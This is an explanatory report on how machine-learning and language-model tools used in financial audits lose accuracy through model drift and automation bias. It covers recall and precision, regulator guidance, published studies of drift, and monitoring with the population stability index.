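# Model drift and automation bias in AI-assisted auditing, and the controls against them

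## What do AI tools do in an audit, and how can they mislead the auditor?

An audit is an independent examination of a company's financial statements. It ends in a written opinion on whether the statements present the company's position fairly under the applicable accounting rules. Shareholders and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot go through the books themselves. Auditors increasingly rely on software to pick out unusual transactions, read documents and draft working papers, which record what the auditor did and concluded. This software can become less accurate without anyone noticing, and an auditor who trusts it may stop checking its output.

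### What an audit promises

The auditor promises reasonable assurance, which auditing standards describe as high but not absolute assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement. The assurance cannot be absolute because auditors test only part of what a company does, many figures in the accounts are estimates, and people who commit fraud forge documents and lie. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. For a company with a yearly profit of £100 million, an auditor might set the threshold at £5 million. The auditor would then be far more concerned about a £10 million overstatement of sales than a £10,000 error in travel expenses, though many small errors can add up to a large one.

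To reach an opinion, an auditor needs evidence such as bank confirmations, contracts, invoices, recalculations and answers from management. The evidence must be sufficient, relevant and reliable. Auditing standards also require professional scepticism, which means staying alert to signs of error or fraud and not taking evidence at face value. This duty applies to software output as much as to what a finance director says.

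Auditors describe the chance of getting the opinion wrong with the audit risk model:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the risk that such a misstatement arises, before any of the company's own checks. Control risk is the risk that those checks fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures then miss it. Inherent risk and control risk depend on the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

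Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk for a company's revenue at 80% and the control risk at 50%, and will accept an audit risk of 5%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%, so the auditor plans procedures that should miss a material misstatement no more than one time in eight. Now suppose these procedures rely on a tool that has become worse than the auditor believes, and they miss 30% of material misstatements. Audit risk is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%, more than double what the auditor meant to accept, and nothing in the audit file shows this. Auditors mostly work with grades such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages, and the three risks are not as independent as the multiplication implies, but a higher detection risk still raises audit risk.

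### Three kinds of tool

In this report, an audit tool is any software that an auditor uses to assess risk or obtain evidence. UK regulators call this an "automated tool or technique". These tools work in quite different ways, so they also go wrong in different ways.

The oldest kind of tool applies fixed rules. Its standard task is journal entry testing, in which the auditor searches a company's accounting records for entries that may reflect error or fraud. A journal entry is a record that moves an amount between accounts, and a large company makes millions a year. The auditor writes down criteria, such as entries to revenue in the last three days of the year, entries made at a weekend, or entries by a senior manager who does not normally make any, and the software lists every entry that meets them. Anyone can read the rules and see why an entry is on the list. However, the rules miss frauds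 that nobody thought of when writing them and frauds by people who know the rules.

Machine-learning models work from examples instead of written criteria. In an audit, they typically score every journal entry for how unusual it is, so that the auditor can start with the highest scores. One common method, the isolation forest, repeatedly splits the entries at random points on random features (the amount, the hour, the pair of accounts). An entry that resembles thousands of others takes many splits to separate from the rest, while an odd one takes only a few. The model repeats this over many random sets of splits and bases the score on the average number needed, with fewer splits giving a higher score. An entry that moves repair costs out of expenses and into the value of a building, and so raises profit, might score high without any rule about repairs, because that pair of accounts rarely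 occurs together. A high score doesn't prove that an entry is wrong, since a proper purchase of another company also looks very odd in the data. The model can also miss a fraud that somebody repeats every month, because the repetition makes it look ordinary.

The newest AI tools use large language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data. They can read a few hundred contracts, identify which contain a lease, and summarise the lease clauses. Bloomberg Law's *EY Arms Auditors With AI as Firm Aims to Sustain Quality Gains* (2025) describes other everyday uses. EY's auditors use the technology to query a library of accounting and auditing guidance, and Deloitte's auditors use it to draft accounting memos. Both firms also use it for the "tie-out", in which figures in the financial statements are matched to supporting documents.

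An agent does more on its own than an assistant. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, describes an agentic system as one that can carry out several tasks toward a goal with some autonomy. It may plan its own steps, call other software, and check intermediate results, with a person stepping in only at certain points. Many of these systems also include the older tools. The FRC lists rule-based validators and anomaly detectors among the components that can be used alongside a language model, so an agent may pass on errors from a scoring model that the auditor never sees directly.

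Language models also make their own kinds of errors, which the FRC sorts into hallucinations (fabricated information), omissions, distortions, faulty reasoning and inconsistencies. The auditor reviewing the pile of contracts could catch a hallucinated lease clause by checking the contract. An omitted lease is worse because nothing in the output prompts the auditor to check.

### Recall and precision

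The same asymmetry holds for every tool that searches for problems, and it is measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of problematic items that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually problematic.

Suppose a company has a million journal entries, 50 of them problematic, and a scoring model flags 400 entries, including 40 of the 50. Its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and its precision is 40 out of 400, or 10%. The auditor who works through the list sees the 360 false alarms and may complain about them, but doesn't complain about the ten problematic entries the model missed, because they aren't on the list. If the model weakens and catches only 25 of the 50 while still flagging 400 entries, recall drops to 50%, but the list looks nearly the same to the auditor because false alarms rise only from 360 to 375.

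Detection risk is related to recall, but it is not simply 100% minus recall. A material misstatement may consist of many entries, any one of which could reveal it, and the auditor normally has other procedures that might catch it. A fall in recall therefore matters more when the tool has replaced more of those procedures.

### How widely auditors use these tools in late 2026

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the largest accounting networks) have all moved language-model tools and agents into ordinary audit work. EY announced on 7 April 2026 that it was building a system of multiple agents into Canvas, its global audit platform. Bramwell (2026) reported in *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* that 130,000 staff use the platform on 160,000 audits and that it processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year. EY expects the agents to support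 every audit activity from beginning to end by 2028, according to the article. In an August 2026 overview for the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, the journalist Christopher Alkan wrote that the agents could already help assign tasks, raise review notes, start requests to clients and answer questions with references. Agents that gather evidence and prepare working papers were due later in the year.

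In April 2025, KPMG was putting AI agents into its audit platform, Clara, for more than 95,000 auditors worldwide (Sibayan, 2025). In November 2026, its US firm launched a version named KPMG Clara intelligence, which places agents inside individual audit procedures and automates initial documentation. KPMG plans to use it in all private company audits from 2027, according to *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* (Umesh, 2026). PwC told Alkan that an AI-integrated process covering the whole audit would be in place for audits of calendar year 2026. Deloitte's Dutch firm has rolled out a tool named Headstart, intended to support virtually all its statutory audits.

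These figures count the people and engagements that a platform reaches. They do not show how often auditors use the agents on it, which may be daily or hardly at all. They also do not measure accuracy, for which EY's announcement gave no figure.

A trial that KPMG disclosed in November 2026 comes closer to a test. In Project Exponential, the firm ran more than 100 agents through all phases of the audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London, while a conventional team audited the same company. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the agents went deeper than the staff in several areas and asked "better questions". One agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents, and an auditor had to step in. People also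 instructed the agents, supplied material from earlier audits and checked the work throughout, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). KPMG did not use the result to sign off the accounts. It plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits, but Burnet cautioned that few companies have data clean enough for this, according to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*.

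Burnet told Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*, that "in most cases" the agents' audit was aligning with the normal one. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the agents were accurate, since they and the staff would also agree if both missed the same misstatement. The claim is also a firm's own account of one engagement.

### Drift, automation bias and over-reliance

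A tool that did well in a trial may do less well two years later because of model drift, a change over time in how well a model performs its task. The cause can be a change in the data or the world, or a new version of the model. For example, a client may move its billing to a new system, or a software supplier may replace the language model an assistant uses. EY told Alkan that it tests and certifies its AI capabilities before release and then monitors them for model drift and other problems.

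Automation bias is the human tendency to favour a tool's output over contrary evidence, or to overlook what the tool did not flag. An auditor shows the first form by accepting the tool's summary even though the contract in hand contradicts it. The second form is harder to detect, because the auditor merely fails to look at an entry with a low score.

Over-reliance means giving a tool's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Unlike automation bias, it depends on the tool as well as the person. An auditor who does not examine any low-scoring entries may be acting sensibly while the model detects nine problems in ten. If drift reduces that to five in ten and the auditor carries on as before, the same habit has become over-reliance.

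### The FRC's three categories of risk

The FRC's guidance, published on 30 March 2026 for the central technical teams that build tools inside audit firms, sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories. The FRC wrote the categories for generative and agentic AI, but they apply equally well to filters and scoring models because none of them depends on a language model.

The first is deficient output, where the tool produces something faulty. The fault may lie in a single component or in how components combine, as when one magnifies a small error made by another. It may also come from the inputs the tool receives while running. In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo, parts of which no longer hold, and gets an answer that lacks important considerations.

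The second category, misuse of output, occurs when a person uses appropriate output wrongly. For example, the lease tool correctly finds and summarises the leases, but the auditor mistakes the result for a summary of the whole contracts. Nobody then checks the contracts for other obligations the company should have recorded. An auditor may also misunderstand the firm's methodology and treat the output of a risk assessment tool as a conclusion when it was meant to inform a judgement.

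In the third case, non-compliant methodology, the tool works and the auditor uses it as instructed, but the instructions fall short of auditing standards. A methodology could plausibly fall short by assuming that testing every item must give better evidence than testing a sample, which would overstate what the auditor knows. Burnet told Ingham that testing all the data instead of a sample gives "quite a different level of assurance". The FRC points out that a procedure covering every item may yield less conclusive evidence about each one than traditional testing would. Scoring a million entries and inspecting invoices for sixty of them produce different kinds of evidence, and there may be no way to compare numerically how persuasive they are.

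Model drift belongs to the first category. A scoring model whose recall has fallen from 80% to 50% produces a deficient list, however carefully anyone reads it. The FRC accordingly treats control over updates to models and other components as a safeguard against deficient output. (Its guidance also speaks of an agent's understanding of its goal "drifting" as the system compresses its instructions during a long task. That happens within a single run and is a different thing from model drift.)

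Automation bias is harder to classify. The FRC's definition of misuse assumes that the output was sound, and an auditor who accepts the weakened model's list has neither misread it nor misunderstood the methodology. The list itself is deficient, and automation bias lets it pass the human review that should have stopped it and enter the audit evidence. In agentic systems, automation bias can act earlier and help produce the deficient output. These systems can include control points, where the system waits for a human decision, and the FRC names automation bias as one reason a person may wrongly let an agent continue.

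The two failures are therefore not independent, and the guidance itself could make them coincide. It allows less extensive review for a tool that consistently did well in testing, which is reasonable as long as the test results still describe the tool. Once the tool has drifted, the lighter review continues even though the results no longer describe the tool.

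## Why does an audit model become less accurate, and by how much?

A test result describes how a model performed on particular data at a particular time. The model can become less accurate afterwards, even if nobody changes it, because companies change how they keep their books, standard-setters change the rules, and people who commit fraud change their methods. In tools built on language models, the model itself may also change.

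### Data drift and concept drift

Two probabilities help separate these causes. Let X be the features the model receives for a journal entry, such as the amount, the hour, the user and the pair of accounts. Let Y be 1 if the entry is actually problematic and 0 if it is not. P(X) describes how common each combination of features is in the ledger. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is the chance that an entry with those features is problematic.

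Data drift is a change in P(X), the distribution of the model's inputs. Suppose a company replaces its accounting system. Clerks used to post entries during the day under their own names, but the new system posts half of them in batches at 2 a.m. under a single user name. This doesn't change whether an entry is correct, but half of the new ledger is now unlike the entries the model was trained on. An acquisition has a similar effect because it adds another company's account codes, currencies and suppliers all at once.

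Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same features now have a different correct answer. A new accounting standard can cause it overnight. Until the end of 2018, a company reporting under international standards could usually record the rent on a five-year office lease as an expense. From 2019, the standard IFRS 16 required companies to show most leases on the balance sheet, as an asset and a debt. A rent entry that was right in December 2018 could therefore be wrong a month later with the same amount, accounts and user, and a model trained on the 2018 ledger could not detect the difference.

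Fraudsters who learn what auditors flag also cause concept drift. If everyone in a finance department knows that entries above £10,000 get a second look, someone hiding a £30,000 payment may split it into four entries of £7,500. Almost all entries of that size used to be legitimate, but now a larger share are fraudulent. P(X) hardly changes, because these are only four entries among a million.

Some events cause both kinds of drift. An acquisition changes the mix of entries, and if the acquired company has weak controls, it also makes a given kind of entry more likely to be wrong. The distinction is still useful because each kind of drift requires a different fix. After pure data drift, old examples of problematic entries remain valid, and the model mainly needs examples of the new ordinary entries. Concept drift makes some of the old labels wrong, and any model trained on those examples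 will learn the wrong answers.

### Why an autoencoder's threshold goes stale

Besides the isolation forest, researchers often use an autoencoder to score journal entries. This is a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses an entry into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the entry from them. Training adjusts the network to make the reconstruction error as small as possible across the whole ledger. For an entry x, this error is the distance between x and its rebuilt version:

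error(x) = ‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖

The network cannot store every entry in so few numbers, so it has to rely on patterns that many entries share. It rebuilds an ordinary sale well and an entry with an unusual pair of accounts badly. The auditor then examines the entries with the highest reconstruction errors. *Continual Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Continuous Auditing* (Hemati, Schreyer and Borth, 2021) reports experiments on payments by two US cities. Each Philadelphia payment had 11 fields, which became 5,588 numbers because every possible value of a field got its own column. The network compressed these to two numbers in its narrowest layer.

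An auditor using such a model needs a threshold above which an error counts as unusual. Suppose the auditor sets it so that 1% of last year's 100,000 entries exceed it, which flags 1,000 entries. The company then moves to its new accounting system. The network wasn't trained to rebuild the new user name and posting times, so errors rise across the ledger and 8% of entries exceed the threshold. Most of these 8,000 flagged entries are harmless. Raising the threshold brings the list back to 1,000, but these are the entries that the new system altered most, and a misposted repair bill that was just above the old threshold is no longer flagged.

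The opposite can happen when the firm retrains the model on the current year's ledger. The network may then also learn to reconstruct the entries from a frequently repeated fraud, so their reconstruction errors fall below the threshold.

Hemati and his co-authors tested a third problem, in which a legitimate activity gradually declines. They took payments published by the cities of Philadelphia and Chicago, drew 10,000 from each of the ten largest departments, and arranged them in ten periods. One department made fewer payments in each successive period, as a business might while a company is closing it. In the last period, the researchers inserted artificial anomalies, including "local" ones, which combine ordinary values in an unusual way. They consider local anomalies more likely to indicate fraud, because fraudsters try to imitate regular entries.

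They first trained a model on only the last period, which they describe as common practice in audits. In Philadelphia, the average error was 6.59 for the closing department's legitimate payments and 7.03 for the local anomalies. In Chicago, the legitimate payments had the higher average error, at 4.27 compared with 3.55 for the anomalies. A threshold low enough to catch most of the anomalies would also have flagged many of the department's legitimate payments.

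The best remedy tested was experience replay, which trains the model on each new period together with a small stored sample of earlier payments. This lowered the closing department's error to 2.24 in Philadelphia and 2.26 in Chicago, while that of the local anomalies rose to 47.69 and 22.23. Continuing to train on each new period alone worked less well. With this method, when the Philadelphia department stopped abruptly, its error exceeded that of the other departments by 1.82, compared with 1.45 for a model trained from scratch. The new training had overwritten what the network had learned about the department, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

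These are differences in error, which Hemati and colleagues did not convert into recall. The drift was also artificial, since nothing about the cities changed except one department. The experiment shows how drift can ruin a threshold, but not how often this happens in practice.

The same group extended the method to several clients at once in *Federated Continual Learning to Detect Accounting Anomalies in Financial Auditing* (Schreyer, Hemati and colleagues, 2022). They trained a shared model on data that stayed with each client, and reported that it could detect anomalies despite shifts between clients and over time. This is evidence that the method can help with drift, but an audit firm would still need to know how much accuracy an ordinary tool loses without it.

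### How recall can fall from 80% to 52%

Recall can also fall when the ledger as a whole looks the same as before. Suppose a company has 100,000 journal entries, 100 of them bad. The model flags 1,000 entries, including 80 of the bad ones, so its recall is 80% (80 ÷ 100) and its precision is 8% (80 ÷ 1,000).

The next year there are again 100,000 entries and 100 bad ones, but 40 of the bad ones take a new form. Perhaps the person behind them now uses an account that ordinary staff use every day. The model still catches 80% of the other 60, but only 10% of the new kind:

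Recall = (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = (48 + 4) ÷ 100 = 52%

If the auditor always reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring entries, precision falls to 52 ÷ 1,000, or 5.2%. If the auditor instead reviews every entry above a fixed threshold, the 28 bad entries that the model no longer flags drop off the list, leaving 972 entries and a precision of 5.3%. Either way, the list is about as long as last year's, but it misses 48 bad entries instead of 20.

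An audit model's recall can fall even when the model itself hasn't changed. Overall recall is the average of the model's recall on each type of bad entry, weighted by how common each type is. It falls when types that the model finds less easily make up a larger share of the bad entries.

Precision is a less reliable sign of drift because it also depends on how many bad entries there are to find. If the company tightens its controls and only 50 entries are bad, a model that has not drifted catches 40 of them and still raises about 920 false alarms. Its precision falls further than the drifted model's.

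| | Bad entries | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 | 20 | 920 | 80% | 8% |
| 40 bad entries take a new form | 100 | 52 | 48 | 948 | 52% | 5.2% |
| Half as many bad entries, no new form | 50 | 40 | 10 | 920 | 80% | 4.2% |

The 10% in this example is an assumption, but research on real ledgers suggests it is not extreme. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) ran nine anomaly detectors on the ledgers of four companies, the largest with 279,975 entries. They had altered 1.5% of the entries to create five types of anomaly, such as an extreme amount or an account the company had never used. On the largest ledger, three of the detectors each put an average of 98 anomalies among their top 100 entries, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were of a single type, the never-used account.

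The nine detectors did much worse when the unfamiliar account was on the other side of the entry (the "contra account"), and none found these entries reliably. This happened because the researchers had given every account its own column in the data, so a new one stood out, but had recorded most contra accounts only by how often they occurred. A fraudster could therefore reduce the chance of detection from almost certain to almost zero by swapping the two sides.

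Some anomalies can't be detected from any single entry. Gronewald and colleagues also used a synthetic ledger in which some payments cleared an invoice from an unrelated transaction. The detector that found the most anomalies in its 1,000 top-ranked entries ranked none of these payments higher than 4,641st. Even a model trained on the correct labels missed all of them in its top 1,000, because it processed one line at a time and the evidence was in the link between the payment and the invoice.

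The study covers one financial year per company, so it does not measure drift. The researchers also created the anomalies themselves, and real misstatements may be easier or harder to find. The study does support the main step of the example, that a detector can have very high recall for one type of bad entry and almost none for a closely related one.

### How tools built on language models change

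A scoring model stays the same until the audit firm or its supplier retrains it. Tools built on language models have more parts that can change, some of which belong to other companies. The supplier may replace the model behind a product name or alter the software that runs it. The audit firm may rewrite the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each request. Many tools also search a library of documents, such as accounting guidance or earlier memos, and add the passages they find to the prompt. The answer can change if someone updates the library or the search returns the passages in a different order.

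Suppose an auditor prompts such a tool to find every contract that contains a lease, and a colleague later shortens the prompt to "list the leases". The tool now skips a logistics contract that gives the company sole use of a warehouse. That contract contains a lease under IFRS 16, although the word "lease" doesn't appear in it. The contracts and the right answers are the same as before, so neither P(X) nor P(Y|X) has changed. This is still model drift, because the tool has become worse at its task.

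A new version of a model can also be better overall but worse at one task. For example, it may improve at mathematics and coding but miss leases that the previous version found, so a firm may need to recertify a tool after an update.

Drift of this kind is easy to confuse with random variation, in which the same tool gives different answers to the same question on the same day. Language models produce text piece by piece, choosing each piece from a range of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely piece. Answers can still vary at zero, partly because suppliers process many customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly alters the calculations. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature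 zero gave 80 different answers in 1,000 identical runs.

Khatchadourian and Franco of IBM measured this variation on financial tasks. In their title, "drift" means differences between identical runs, not changes over time. They tested five models on three tasks, which were answering questions about US banks' annual reports, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries. They made 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature. At temperature zero, the two smallest models gave identical answers every time. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so only 12.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 3.5% to 36%). The other two models gave identical answers to the annual-report questions 75% and 56% of the time.

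The researchers recommend small models for regulated work on this basis. Five models are too few to show that size is the cause, since the models also differ in who made them and how they run. More importantly for an audit, consistency is not accuracy. The main measure treats two answers as different if even one character differs, so a tool that reports the same wrong number of leases 16 times scores 100%. (The researchers also tracked changes in figures and citations separately, which matter more to an auditor than changes in wording.)

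A firm has to compare many runs to separate drift from random variation. Suppose a tool searches contracts that contain 100 known leases. Over 20 runs, it finds between 84 and 96 of them, with an average of 90. After an update, 20 more runs find between 80 and 92, with an average of 86. The spread within each set of runs is random variation, and the fall in the average is probably drift. A firm that ran the tool only once before the update and once after might find 86 leases and then 91, and wrongly conclude that the tool had improved.

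Faults on the supplier's side can be hard to classify as either drift or random variation. According to Khatchadourian and Franco, Anthropic reported in September 2025 that an error in its software had made its model Claude produce random anomalies at certain batch sizes. A customer would have seen extra randomness, but the problem began at some point and lowered the quality of the answers until the company fixed it.

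### How much accuracy do models lose over time?

A limited search of research preprints found no published measurement of drift in a tool used on live audits, though audit firms and regulators may hold figures or have published them elsewhere. Such measurements would be hard to produce because the right answers arrive late or never. In payment fraud, confirmation typically takes one to six months, according to *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*. For accounting fraud, Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, quotes an average of five years between a fraud and the US regulator's enforcement release. Estimates of drift therefore come from tasks that resemble an audit in some respects.

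#### Predicting accounting fraud

Models that predict accounting fraud in listed companies are among the closest substitutes for audit models, because they predict real misstatements. *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms Using a Machine Learning Approach* (2020), by Yang Bao and four co-authors, is the best-known example. Their model used 28 figures from each company's annual accounts. They counted a year as fraudulent if the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, later took enforcement action over that year's accounts.

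Bao's team used an out-of-time test, which trains a model on earlier years and tests it on later ones. They trained the model on data from 1991 to 2001 to predict fraud in 2003, then moved forward one year at a time until 2008. Each year, they flagged the 1% of companies with the highest scores. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (2020), reports an average AUC of 0.725 for the model, against 0.672 for an older statistical model. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest case, so random guessing would score 0.5.

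The yearly results in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker, 2021), taken from the team's published files, look like a steep decline. The model correctly flagged eight fraud cases in 2003, then four, two, one, one and none in the next five years, and its precision fell from 13.3% to zero.

Concept drift might explain this, if companies committed fraud in new ways that the training data did not yet include. The model's age cannot, because the team retrained it for every test year. Incomplete fraud labels are another possible explanation. Gow quotes the team as saying that regulators reduced enforcement from about 2009, which is why the test stops at 2008. With a typical delay of five years, a fraud committed in 2007 would have appeared in an enforcement release around 2012, when the SEC was pursuing fewer cases. If the SEC never acted on a fraud, the test counted a correct flag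 as a false alarm.

Walker also found that the results overstated the model's accuracy. When a fraud lasts several years, the same company can appear in both the training data and the test data, and the model may then recognise the company instead of the signs of fraud. Bao's team had a safeguard against this, but it failed for 17 of the 413 enforcement cases because they carried two different identifiers. Those 17 cases supplied 10 of the model's 16 correct flags. When Walker restored the original identifiers, the model found nine cases and its precision was 2.5%, slightly below the 2.63% the team had reported for the older model.

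In *A Response to "Critique of an Article on Machine Learning"*, Bao, Ke and colleagues maintained that their conclusions stood. They later conceded in an erratum, quoted in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report* (2023), that the error had "helped model performance". In the corrected results, their model found 10 cases and the older model found 8. Its score for ranking frauds near the top of the list fell from 0.049 to 0.0237, below the older model's score. Gow argued that this overturned the paper's central result.

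Walker's corrected yearly figures still decline, from four cases to three, one, none, one and none, but nine cases are too few to estimate a rate of drift. The dispute shows how a firm could mistake a bad test for drift. If a tool's test score was too high, the tool will seem to get worse as soon as auditors start using it, even if nothing has changed.

#### Evidence from other industries

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, isolated the effect of age more carefully. They combined four standard types of model with 32 sets of data on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for dates up to several years later. By choosing thousands of different starting dates, the researchers could compare young and old models without depending on what happened in any one year.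 They measured the change as a ratio of squared errors:

Relative error = error at a given age ÷ error when new

A value of 2 means the average squared error has doubled. The researchers found that performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data. This does not mean that the models lost 91% of their accuracy.

Some models got worse gradually, but others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for a year before its errors grew, while a simpler model on the same data remained accurate throughout. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the predictions became more erratic. These problems appeared even though the researchers had chosen data without sudden changes, so an audit firm cannot assume that a model is still accurate because little changed at the client that year.

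These tasks all involved predicting a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and none was an audit task. Finding 100 bad entries among 100,000 is different because nearly all the entries are ordinary and recall depends only on the 100 bad ones. The results are good evidence that models often become less accurate over time, but auditors cannot use them to predict how fast recall will fall.

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained an isolation forest to detect rare events in payment transactions, using the earliest 60% of the data, and divided the rest into four successive periods. Between the first period and the last, the unchanged model's F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. More than half of the input features had shifted in every period, but statistical tests detected no concept drift. This seems to be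 a clear case of data drift making a model worse.

The comparison with retrained models makes it less clear that the model's age caused the decline. Ozechi trained four more isolation forests, one on each later period, and they declined as well. The best of them scored 0.30 in the first period and 0.22 in the last, so the old model's disadvantage did not grow, though it should have if age had been the main problem. The later frauds were probably harder for any isolation forest to find. The share of fraudulent transactions also fell, from 4.32% to 3.75%, which lowers precision for the reason shown in the table above.

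The other study, *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), reports a larger fall. Its model's AUC fell from 0.977 on validation data to 0.853 on a later period, and its average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Illicit transactions had also become rarer in this study, which would reduce average precision on its own. It would not reduce AUC, which measures how often the model ranks an illicit transaction above a legitimate one, regardless of how many there are of each. Some of the decline therefore came from the model becoming worse at telling the two apart, although the figures do not show whether a newly trained model would have done better.

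#### What retraining can and cannot repair

Retraining on recent data helped a little in Ozechi's study, raising F1 by 6.4% to 9.5% over the static model. But in *CAShift* (2025), a study of detecting attacks from the activity logs of cloud systems, retraining an autoencoder on all available data tended to make it worse. The researchers suspected that the model had fitted the new data too closely.

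An audit tool that learns from the auditor's reviews can also find more anomalies without finding many more types of them. Gronewald and his co-authors simulated this on their synthetic ledger, which contained eight types of anomaly. The model presented its highest-scoring entries, a simulated auditor correctly marked each one as anomalous or normal, and the model retrained on the answers before presenting more. After 100 reviews, this process had found an average of 68.3 anomalies, compared with 40.0 for the original ranking, but the number of types found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. When the researchers repeated the process without giving the model the answers, it found 3.3 types.

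The test used one artificial ledger and three repetitions, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the same mechanism would affect any tool of this design, because the auditor reviews only the entries that the model ranks highly, and the model then learns to find more of the same. In the example of the 100 bad entries, the auditor would see 48 of the old form and 4 of the new one. Retraining on the auditor's answers could make the model better at finding the old form while most of the new entries stayed off the list.

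## How can a firm detect drift when the right answer is rarely known?

The usual way to check whether a model has become less accurate is to compare its outputs with later outcomes. Banks can do this with loans. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%. Twelve months later the lender counts the defaults, and a number far from five suggests that the model is no longer accurate. An audit firm can't count its errors on a set date like this, because most of what its tools and staff miss either never comes to light or surfaces years later.

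### The missing outcomes

The evidence on undetected cases mainly concerns fraud. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had already begun. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied these clients in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* and estimated that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

Some misstatements surface in a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The PCAOB (2025), the US audit regulator, put the rate of serious restatements, known as "Big R", at around 3% a year from 2005 to 2024. In a study by the Center for Audit Quality, a US industry body, 7% of Big R restatements involved fraud, according to Mayer Brown's *CAQ report on financial statement restatement trends*. At these rates, a firm with 1,000 listed clients might see 30 Big R restatements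 a year, about two of them involving fraud, which is far too few to track a tool's recall. A restatement also shows only that the audit as a whole missed something, because the tool may have flagged the entry and the auditor may have dismissed it.

A finding in a regulator's inspection means that the auditor did not obtain enough suitable evidence, but the accounts may still be correct. In a 2025 survey of audit regulators, 292 of 836 inspected audits of listed companies had at least one finding, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*.

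The firm's own files can make a drifting tool look as good as before. In the earlier example, a tool caught 80 of 100 bad entries in one year and 52 of 100 in the next. If the auditor learns of bad entries only through the tool, recall calculated from the audit file is 80 out of 80 in the first year and 52 out of 52 in the second, or 100% both times. The auditor can see that the tool found fewer bad entries, but that would also happen if the company had tightened its controls.

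### Monitoring the inputs

Without outcomes, a firm can still check whether a tool receives the kind of data it was built for. Banks, whose regulators expect them to monitor their models, do this while they wait for defaults. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the distribution of a feature now with its distribution when the model was built. The analyst divides the feature into bins and adds up one term for each bin:

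PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

The expected shares come from the original data and the actual shares from the current data. Suppose an audit firm sorts a company's journal entries by size:

| Size of entry | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
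| £1,000 to £10,000 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over £10,000 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The PSI is 0.063. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. The change in the example therefore raises no alert, even though the share of large entries has grown by half. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis and calls them arbitrary, because Lewis did not tie them to a defined size of shift or to the sample size.

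Simulations by Potgieter and his co-authors show how sample size affects the PSI. With 50 borrowers in ten equal bins and no change in the population, chance alone pushed the PSI to 0.25 or more in 23.6% of simulations. With 500 borrowers and a real shift worth 0.1, the PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of simulations. They count the second result as a failure too, which is debatable, because a shift worth 0.1 is well below 0.25 and the larger sample measured it more accurately. A more important weakness for an audit firm is that neither the 0.1 nor the 0.25 threshold corresponds to any particular loss of recall.

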